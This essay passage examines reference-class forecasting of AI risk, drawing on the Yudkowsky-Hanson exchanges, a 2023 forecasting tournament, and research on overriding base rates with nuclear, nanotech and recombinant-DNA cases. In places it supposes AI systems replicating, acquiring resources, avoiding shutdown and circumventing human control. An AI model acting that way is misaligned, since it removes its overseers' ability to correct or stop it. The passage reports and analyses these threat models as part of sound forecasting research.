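Yudkowsky said that if he had to play reference-class tennis, his class would be fundamental changes in how design happens. Its two earlier members are the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, which could design things without waiting for evolution. Anyone who expected things to carry on roughly as before would have been badly wrong both times. He offered this class to show how easy the game is. Whatever happens with AI, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the origin of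 life, the invention of agriculture, or a failed prophecy.

| Reference class | Record | Forecast for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | None came true, by taw's count | No new world |
| Major inventions | None of about 100 ended humanity | Extinction risk near 0%, or 1 in 102 by Laplace's rule |
| General-purpose technologies | Changed economies over decades | Large but gradual change |
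| Growth modes | Three jumps to much faster growth | An economy that doubles in weeks |
| More intelligent successor species | About a dozen predecessors, all gone | Extinction risk near 100%, or 13 in 14 by Laplace's rule |
| Changes in how design happens | Two, both enormous | Far more change than past trends suggest |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different outcomes. An economy could double every few weeks without anybody dying, and a technology could spread slowly and still end in disaster. But the forecasts based on inventions and successor species conflict, since they put the risk of the same event at about 1% and about 93% respectively.

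### Why counting cannot settle it

Both counts could be accurate. AI is an invention, and it may also become more intelligent than the species that made it, so it fits both descriptions. More research on the history of inventions would make the 1% more precise without showing that it is the right number to use.

A commenter on taw's climate post illustrated the difficulty with someone who meets a bear. The bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are not dangerous, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are. Taw joked that most carnivores are tiny insects, so that class is even safer, while animals bigger than a person tend to be dangerous. Nobody who meets a bear needs these statistics, because everybody knows that a bear's strength and claws can kill a person. That knowledge about causes is also why "larger than a person" seems a sensible class, unlike "brown".

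*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the point more carefully. Suppose someone asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. Hanson's growth modes have always taken a long time to replace each other, but we know that this doesn't help answer the question because we have already thought about what bombs do. Similarly, a forecaster has to reason about causes before deciding that growth modes are a suitable class for AI, and so can't present the resulting forecast as an alternative to reasoning about causes.

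Hanson replied that his critic had no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change things, and was appealing only to uncertainty. He also thought the disaster scenario needed several further assumptions, each unlikely. His first objection is reasonable, because showing that someone else's class rests on a judgement about causes does not make your own judgement better. The critic had only a general argument that very capable AI designs exist and should not be hard to reach.

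This difficulty is an instance of the philosophical reference class problem discussed earlier. In practice, the problem is mild when people agree about causes. For example, people rarely argue for long about the right class for a student's next essay. Governments can also fix a class before anyone knows whom it will favour, as taw noted of cost forecasts for public projects. Neither remedy is available for AI, because people already disagree about what drives it and know what answer each class will give.

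### A test for classes, and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky wanted to limit the outside view to cases, such as homework, where the new case is at least as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. To see whether anything else qualifies, he suggested dropping the words "outside view" and writing out the bare facts. For homework, the facts are that student after student finished much later than planned, which is a good reason to ignore a student who says that this time will be different. For Hanson's forecast, the facts are four periods and their doubling times, which give no such reason to dismiss a claim that this time will be different. The experiments with students don't provide one either, because they were not about AI or economic growth.

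This is persuasive against anyone who uses the homework experiments to end a discussion about AI. But the test is less useful for choosing between classes than it looks. Fire, the printing press and aspirin have so little in common that AI may be no more different from them than they are from each other, and the class of inventions would then pass. So might Hanson's class, which runs from the brains of early animals to modern industry. The more varied a class is, the more easily a new case fits into it. To prevent this, a forecaster has to ask whether the cases are alike in the respects that affect the outcome, which is again a question about causes.

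In the comments, Hanson objected to the suggestion that he had tried to end the conversation, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this. Hanson also said that the inside and outside views are the ends of a continuum, because every forecast describes the world through abstractions, such as "doubling time" or "intelligence". Outside views tend to use abstractions based on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views tend to use abstractions about internal workings and link them in longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the important question was how well grounded the abstractions are. He asked Yudkowsky what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when they relied on those abstractions.

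Hanson had argued in *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008) that new theories are so easy to invent that people should test them first where there is plenty of evidence. An astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to explain the voids between galaxies, for example, should look for some of it nearby before believing that it fills the voids. Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said yes, but that anyone with doubts should test the markets on questions that come up often and are answered soon. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he added that everything is new at some point and people always make sense of it using what they learned from older things. His own abstractions came mostly from the economics of growth, where other researchers had already used them.

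Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, if a forecaster could use only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. So his rule can fail when something unprecedented appears. But those observers would not necessarily have done better with untested ideas, since they would have had many to choose from and no way to tell which was right.

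The rule also counts less against the argument from self-improvement than it did in 2008. Researchers have used familiar software to estimate the returns parameter, which comes from the economics of growth, and METR has measured a speed-up at one AI company. "Self-improving" therefore now has some of the nearby evidence that Hanson asked for, though none of it tests what happens once people are no longer involved.

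Hanson also wanted to settle the dispute about methods with data. When taw doubted that vague reasoning about causes does better than chance, Hanson agreed that it would be good to collect many past topics, record what each style of analysis suggested at the time, and see which turned out to be right. He noted that this would mean taking an outside view of the claim itself.

### Saying which method, and using several classes

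Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, has proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed people using it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The outside view got its good reputation from experiments that tested reference classes, so he thought the other methods did not deserve that reputation. He did not object to any of the methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

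Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo thought even that would help, because listeners would be prompted to ask which class was used and why. Another reader suggested a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", since "the" implies there is only one. Either change would make it easier to notice when someone has picked a class to suit a conclusion. But Hanson, taw and Alexander all named the classes they were using and still disagreed.

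The other common suggestion is to use several classes at once. Giving equal weight to the 1 in 102 from inventions and the 13 in 14 from successor species produces an average of 47%. If inventions get 90% of the weight, the average is about 10%, and if they get 99%, it is about 2%. The forecast then depends mostly on the weights, which aren't based on any count of cases.

The combined estimate also depends on how the forecaster averages. Some prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives less influence to a single high estimate. This produces 26% instead of 47% with equal weights, and 2% instead of 10% with 90% of the weight on inventions. Adding overlapping classes also changes the result. If a forecaster adds general-purpose technologies as a third class and, for simplicity, gives it the same 1% as inventions, the plain average falls from 47% to 32%, although electricity was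 already among the inventions and there is no new evidence. Forecasters who can't get the answer they want by choosing one class could therefore still move the average toward it by adding more.

Another commenter on taw's post recommended taking the overlap between classes to get a smaller and more relevant one. This might work for climate scientists, but for AI the overlap between inventions and more intelligent successors is empty, because no earlier invention was more intelligent than its inventors.

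Taw's better idea was to use different classes for different parts of a question. The record of politicised science could guide a forecast of how far the climate would change, and the record of doomsday predictions a forecast of how much people would suffer. The same approach suits AI. Earlier software is a fair guide to how quickly research gets harder, electricity to how quickly firms reorganise, and computer worms or introduced species to how far something spreads once it copies itself. Each class then covers only the part of the problem where its causes seem to match. Combining the parts still requires a model of how AI could lead to the outcome, so the result is partly an inside view, but opponents can at least argue about one part at a time.

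### Eight weeks of argument

Prolonged argument may achieve little. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics started from the slow pace of most change, while concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species. After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups' median estimates were only slightly closer.

The two groups do not seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The debate accounted for only part of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more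 attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on them, while sceptics tended to doubt that they help anyone to forecast. This disagreement affects the missing-mechanism argument because usually only theory supports its fourth step, that the new cause bears on the outcome. The sceptics would change their minds if they saw a dangerous ability demonstrated.

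Participants therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change somebody's estimate of the risk by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good one with a participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks the answer to some question has a 20% chance of being yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

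20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%,

which is where the participant started. It has to be, because someone who expected on balance to become less worried should already be less worried. What makes the question useful is that the two answers lead to such different estimates.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would confirm for the sceptics something they had known only from theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without these abilities. So both sides accepted replication as relevant evidence, although they had begun from different reference classes. The replication tests described earlier address part of this question, since they measured, among other abilities,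 obtaining resources and keeping copies running.

Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many other AI abilities did not look like strong cruxes. So it would not be surprising if the rapid progress since 2023 had left many participants about as far apart as before.

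Differences over timing explained more of the disagreement. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among sceptics. Such outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. A sceptic who reasons that the world usually changes slowly may therefore accept much of the concerned group's account but expect it to take centuries longer.

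Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. Staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, while most of the sceptics were generalists. The groups' different starting points could therefore reflect their training or their friends as much as anything about AI. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

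*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from different material. It used an automated method to analyse what prominent AI optimists and pessimists had said on Lex Fridman's podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their moral values. This would be expected if people choose a reference class to fit causal beliefs they already hold, though neither project tested that directly.

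Most of the 2023 questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record up to 2030 should increase trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

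## How overriding a base rate has turned out

People have overruled statistical forecasts of ordinary events for decades, and researchers have counted how often it helped, though nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100. An override is a forecaster's decision to depart from a base rate or statistical rule because of something particular to the case. The best-known example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954).

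Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula for predicting who will go to the cinema. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going tonight, based on his age, subject and introversion score. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula doesn't include broken legs because none appeared in the 500 cases used to build it or the 250 more used to check it.

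This is the missing-mechanism argument, and here it is plainly correct. The sociologist has no figures for professors with broken legs, but everyone knows from experience how serious injuries affect activities that require walking. Meehl pointed out that the broken leg belongs to that larger, well-understood class. The sociologist can therefore drop the formula's rate without guessing what should replace it. The leg is also certainly broken, and the effect is so large that nobody needs to estimate it carefully.

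### Too many broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust agreed that an expert should overrule a formula on noticing a decisive fact it omits, such as a broken leg. But they found that experts see such exceptions too often. When clinicians were free to depart from a statistical rule, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

Leli and Filskov compared a statistical rule with clinicians at diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same test results, experienced clinicians got 58% right and inexperienced ones 63%. When clinicians also saw the rule's answers, the experienced ones got 75% right and the inexperienced ones 68%. Both groups improved, but they would have done better still by using the rule's answer in every case.

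A rule that is right 83% of the time gets 17 cases in 100 wrong. If a clinician reverses its answer in 20 of those 100 cases, at least 11 of the reversals must correct errors for the clinician to do better than the rule. Someone who picked the 20 cases at random would correct 3.4 errors and introduce 16.6 new ones on average, lowering the success rate to about 70%. To improve on the rule, a clinician therefore has to find patients for whom it is more likely to be wrong than right, and noticing that a patient is unusual is not enough to show this.

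In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 136 studies comparing informal expert judgement with statistical prediction. The experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

### Managers and their sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods use software to predict next month's sales from past sales. Managers then change the figure if they know of something the software doesn't, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

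*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed figures for the three manufacturers among the four companies. "Larger" here means above the median size for that company and direction.

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adjustments | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before adjustment | 29.1% | 46.9% |
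| Average error after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Smaller adjustments in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Larger adjustments in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Only slightly more than half of the smaller upward adjustments went in the right direction. Even so, the median error of the forecasts managers raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the increase in average error came from a minority of very bad adjustments.

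Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward adjustments, the remaining ones would have reduced it by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor results of upward adjustments on optimism, since managers wanted their promotions to succeed and their marketing colleagues were enthusiastic too. They think large adjustments did better because managers who might have to explain a big mistake usually waited for reliable information, while many small adjustments were made only to show that the manager was doing the job.

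Managers often adjusted the software's forecast too far, even when they had a good reason to change it. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were too large, another third were too small, and the rest went in the wrong direction. Forecasts with larger adjustments were also more biased. A larger adjustment was a fair sign that the manager knew something, but managers were poor at judging how much the forecast should change.

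At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling that figure a forecast, so the larger error does not necessarily mean they judged demand badly. Similarly, people may prepare for a catastrophe without thinking it likely, so a decision to prepare does not always mean they have set aside the base rate.

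*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six datasets and found that people's adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. The study found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, although that is the usual justification for letting them adjust its forecasts. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

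### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Judges in many American courts see an algorithm's risk estimate before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

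These overrides are hard to assess because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use differences between stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release fewer people would not appear worse at judging risk.

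On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin. After allowing for chance variation in the results, an estimated 10% did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as about 12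 percentage points, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such pattern.

Some people can improve on a good statistical rule, but Angelova and colleagues could identify the judges who did only by analysing at least 100 cases for each judge. They could not have identified these judges by seniority or by willingness to overrule the algorithm.

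### Projects that nobody thinks are comparable

Project managers often override a base rate before anyone has calculated it, by saying that their project is unique. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the leaders of 219 information technology projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated chance of an overrun of 76% or more was 1% for projects rated 1 and 37% for projects rated 10.

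In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter account for managers, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues say they then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher, and found an earlier, similar project for every one. One manager had given the top score to installing a standard warehouse program in the Czech Republic. The same company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in that country.

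Flyvbjerg and colleagues show clearly that managers call projects unique when they are not. They also conclude that believing a project is unique makes it go worse, because managers who believe this don't learn from earlier projects, but their data don't establish this. They interviewed the leaders after the projects had ended, so a leader whose budget had doubled might well have decided only afterwards that the project was unique. They admit that they cannot rule this out statistically. They also found no significant link between perceived uniqueness and late completion (in 108 projects) or the benefits delivered (in 38).

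The researchers even say that truly unique projects hardly exist. They have asked hundreds of managers for an example, and none has convinced them. When someone suggested text messaging, others in the room objected that the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine had come before it. The claim goes too far, because if the telegraph is a precedent for text messaging, then almost anything has a precedent, whether or not the two share the causes that matter.

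In 2004, a Swedish official found a good way to estimate how much it might cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations, although no country had yet carried out a planned programme of this kind. Flyvbjerg at first said he couldn't help because he had no data on similar projects. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's figures for cost overruns on roads, bridges and railways as a minimum. Dismantling the stations would take longer and had almost no precedent, so it should carry more risk than building things people had built for centuries. Sweden adopted the approach and planned to revise the estimate as more evidence arrived.

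The official kept the base rate even though it came from the wrong class, because he knew which way it was likely to be wrong. The same method helps much less when the recorded rate is zero, as it is for human extinction caused by an invention, because a minimum of zero doesn't rule out any estimate.

### Where false alarms are common

In all three studies, the new cases came from much the same process as the old ones. The algorithm's designers had tested it on earlier defendants in the same city, and managers were forecasting sales of products they already sold. Real broken legs are rare under those conditions, so most of the time when people think they see one, they will be wrong.

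Suppose experts recognise 90% of genuine exceptions but mistake 10% of ordinary cases for exceptions. If 1% of cases are genuine exceptions, then in 1,000 cases the experts spot 9 of the 10 exceptions and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 ordinary cases, so only about 8% of the exceptions they report are real. If 30% of cases are genuine exceptions, they spot 270 of the 300 exceptions and wrongly flag 70 of the 700 ordinary cases, so about 79% of the exceptions they report are real.

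A poor record in a stable setting therefore doesn't imply an equally poor record where causes are changing. The bail study's data end in March 2020, when the court suspended the algorithm because of the pandemic, so we can't tell from them whether the judges or the old rule would have done better afterwards.

The studies give good reason to distrust the feeling that a case is special, because people have that feeling even about ordinary projects such as warehouse software. They are much weaker evidence against an argument that identifies a specific new cause and explains its effect. To see how such arguments have turned out, we have to look at cases where a technology did introduce something new.

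### Nuclear explosives

| Technology | Past cases and their record | New mechanism | Quantity that had to be large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Chemical explosives, improving slowly | Chain reaction | Further fissions caused by each fission |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Machines, none of which had multiplied by itself | Machines that build copies of themselves | Working copies each machine makes in the open |
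| Engineered organisms | Laboratory microbes, which rarely caused outbreaks outside | Genes moved between species | Spread of the altered microbe outside the laboratory, and the harm it does |

Explosives improved slowly from the invention of gunpowder until the Second World War. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), by 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected small gains.

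Physicists already knew that atomic nuclei contained vast amounts of energy, but their experiments used far more energy than they released. They could break up a nucleus by firing particles at it, but nearly all the particles missed. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in these transformations was talking "moonshine".

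In London, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a mechanism that all those experiments lacked. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each reaction could set off two more, and the inefficiency of starting the first one would not matter.

Everything depended on k, the same average that later decided whether Fermi's reactor would run. If k is 0.9, so that each reaction causes 0.9 further ones on average, one initial reaction leads to a total of

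1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

reactions, and then the process dies out. If k is 2, the eightieth doubling produces more than 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 but did not know of an element that would sustain one. He tested several without success and had almost given up by the end of 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard later recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that uranium gave out about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Many of those neutrons would still escape or be absorbed without causing fission, and Fermi did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942. A bomb also needed uranium or plutonium of a kind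 that was very hard to produce, and the first test took place in July 1945.

Rutherford was wrong to treat the reactions he knew, which he described correctly, as a guide to all possible ones. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction could have overturned the record, but it didn't justify a confident forecast of nuclear power in 1933, because he knew of no material in which it would work and wouldn't for another five years. A careful forecaster would have given nuclear power a small probability in 1933 and raised it sharply in 1939.

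AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first nuclear bombs represented about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in explosive power per kilogram, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the trend. It found no clear improvement in cost. In 2014 prices, an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the cost of the whole programme, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they suggest that a forecaster who kept the old trend in 1940 would have been very wrong about power per kilogram and not obviously wrong about cost.

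AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy, rather than to the chain reaction. This seems right, although nobody could have used that energy in a bomb without a chain reaction. Grace makes a related distinction when she discusses nuclear energy as an analogy for AI. A reactor changes suddenly from almost inert to highly reactive, whereas the jump in the power of weapons took several years. An AI that rapidly improves itself would resemble the reactor, so we can't infer from the figure of 7,000 years how large or how fast such an improvement would be.

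The bomb project also produced a proposed mechanism that turned out not to work. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. No earlier explosion had ignited the air, but none had been nearly as hot, so that record gave little reassurance. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that it would not happen, and in a 1946 report Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Here, too, physicists compared two quantities to decide whether the new cause mattered.

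### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would be able to build things, including more assemblers, atom by atom. Earlier machines had never multiplied out of control, but Drexler had good grounds for not relying on that record, because they couldn't copy themselves from raw materials.

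He imagined an assembler in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion machines.

Eric Drexler calculated that self-copying replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their chemicals did not run out first. He warned that replicators able to live on natural materials might spread too quickly for anyone to stop. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

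The calculation shows how quickly doubling adds up, but the chemicals would run out long before then. Outside the bottle, each machine would have to find energy and the right materials, and make more than one working copy before something destroyed it. Bacteria can double in twenty minutes but have not overrun the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler argued that engineered machines might be tougher than bacteria and use energy better, but he had no such machine to test.

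Drexler revised his view of the danger in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), written with Chris Phoenix. They argued that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators. A desktop-sized factory could contain many tiny machines, fixed in place, that are supplied with prepared chemicals and cannot feed on anything in nature. Such factories could still make parts for more factories, so production could grow quickly without anything able to survive outside. Phoenix and Drexler still thought that someone could build a dangerous replicator, but only with great difficulty and for little benefit. They wanted such machines banned, and considered new weapons made with nanotechnology a more serious problem.

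So they lowered the probability that anyone would build the mechanism, which is P(M operates) in the earlier formula, but did not refute the mechanism itself. Other scientists, notably the chemist Richard Smalley, doubted that assemblers were possible. Nobody has built one of the kind Drexler described, so there has been no test of what a free-living replicator would do. The base rate has held for forty years, but this is only weak evidence that it would have held if the new cause had appeared.

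### Engineered organisms

Genetic engineering did introduce a new mechanism. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from one species and join them to the DNA of another. Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

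Laboratories had been growing dangerous microbes for about a century. Workers sometimes caught the diseases they studied, but outbreaks beyond the laboratory were rare. That record covered natural microbes, but nobody had experience with microbes that combined genes from unrelated species. In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

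They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would take place in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. They also recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, issued rules along these lines in 1976.

As with worms and introduced species, an altered bacterium that escaped would still have had to establish itself in people or the environment, spread, and cause disease to do harm. Researchers tested some of these steps. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In experiments published in 1979, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes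 of Health began to relax the rules at about the same time.

Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. The precautions may have prevented accidents, particularly in the early years, when nobody knew which experiments were safe, so this record alone doesn't show that the biologists should have kept the old base rate. The later years are better evidence, because researchers did far more of this work under looser rules and still caused no known harm. Ordinary experiments of this kind therefore probably carried little risk from the start. That conclusion does not extend to experiments intended to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, which are more likely to produce what the biologists feared in 1975.

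The biologists could also act before settling the argument. They treated the missing mechanism as a reason to collect evidence under controlled conditions, and a pause of several months did them little harm. This worked partly because they could test small numbers of weakened bacteria first and then gradually relax the rules.

### The missing record of overrides

The nuclear case is a counterexample to any rule that forecasters should always keep a base rate until they have past cases with the new cause. By mid-1939, physicists had good reason to expect a break with the record of chemical explosives, although nobody had set off a nuclear explosive. In the nanotechnology and bacteria cases, however, a plausible mechanism existed for decades without the feared result. In all these cases, people learned more by investigating how strong the mechanism was, or whether anyone would build it, than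 by arguing about whether the technology was new.

One success in these three cases does not establish that such arguments succeed about a third of the time. The nanotechnology case has no result to score because no dangerous replicator has ever been built, and precautions affected the result for engineered bacteria. Whether the nuclear case is a success depends on the outcome chosen. Chain reactions transformed the power of weapons, but they have not so far ended humanity, so it is still unknown whether overriding the base rate for extinction in 1945 was right.

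These examples are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Few people now remember polywater, a supposed new form of water that chemists studied in the 1960s. In 1969 the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that it might grow by converting ordinary water, and so might be the most dangerous material on Earth. No ordinary chemical had ever threatened the oceans, but Donahoe thought this one had a new mechanism. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Old journals may contain many more such warnings, and a list drawn from memory will include too few of them.

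Hindsight also affects how we describe the cases. Szilard's idea was one speculation among many in 1933, but it now looks like the obvious objection to Rutherford because we know that fission works. Someone in 1933 who accepted every speculation of similar quality would have made many bad forecasts.

The closest thing to a systematic record is AI Impacts' collection of sudden jumps in technology, which has grown since the early count cited in the discussion of self-improvement. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that a search of 37 trends found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which covers 38 trends, finds jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them and at least a hundred years in 15. Some of the hundred-year jumps did not clearly depart from the earlier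 trend, so they are not counted among the ten events.

The researchers picked trends in which they already suspected a jump, so AI Impacts (2015) treats these numbers as only a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The collection also doesn't record whether anybody forecast each jump because of a new mechanism, or how many similar forecasts failed. Jumps can also happen without a new mechanism. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship mainly because its builders decided to make it so.

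In 2008, Yudkowsky wondered how causal reasoning had compared with trend lines and could not think of a case where the two had conflicted. Rutherford and Szilard provide one, but no systematic record of such conflicts in technology seems to exist. To compile one, researchers would have to search old journals, newspapers and government reports for claims that a new cause made past experience irrelevant. They would need to write down the reference class, the mechanism and the forecast before looking up the outcome, and include warnings that came to nothing, such as those about polywater. This would be a stricter version of the count Hanson proposed in 2005.

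## When the argument can excuse any forecast

Donahoe could name a new mechanism when he warned about polywater. Almost anyone who wants to set aside a base rate can do the same, because every new thing has some feature that its predecessors lacked. If any such feature were enough to exempt a case, no base rate would ever apply. Forecasters can require the feature to be relevant to the outcome, but relevance is easy to assert when there are no past cases to check it against.

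New technology makes the mistake easier to make. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), new projects often use non-standard technologies and designs, which leads managers to overestimate how much their project differs from others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that people confuse what is new to them with what is new to the world.

When Hanson published his forecast of the next growth mode in 2008, he also warned readers to expect excuses for treating it as an exception. In the passage that *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes, he advised them to keep an open but wary mind. He suspected that people prefer the inside view partly because it lets them show off what they know.

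This describes people's habits fairly, but it doesn't help anyone tell an excuse from a good reason. Someone who has predicted objections may even take each one as a sign that they are right. Yudkowsky complained that the post made further argument look like vanity.

### A difference for every objection

*But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) makes the fullest case that people use the missing-mechanism argument to set aside any base rate. It gives three historical arguments that people overstate the risk from AI, each with the usual reply.

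- **Control.** People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would be stronger and more alien.
- **Optimisation.** Humans and chimpanzees don't pursue any goal with complete single-mindedness, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find substitutes to pursue and workarounds that nobody can foresee.
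- **Self-improvement.** No company has fired its programmers to buy more chips, and the supply of chips limits progress. The reply is that a system one step above us would get around limits that look binding to us.

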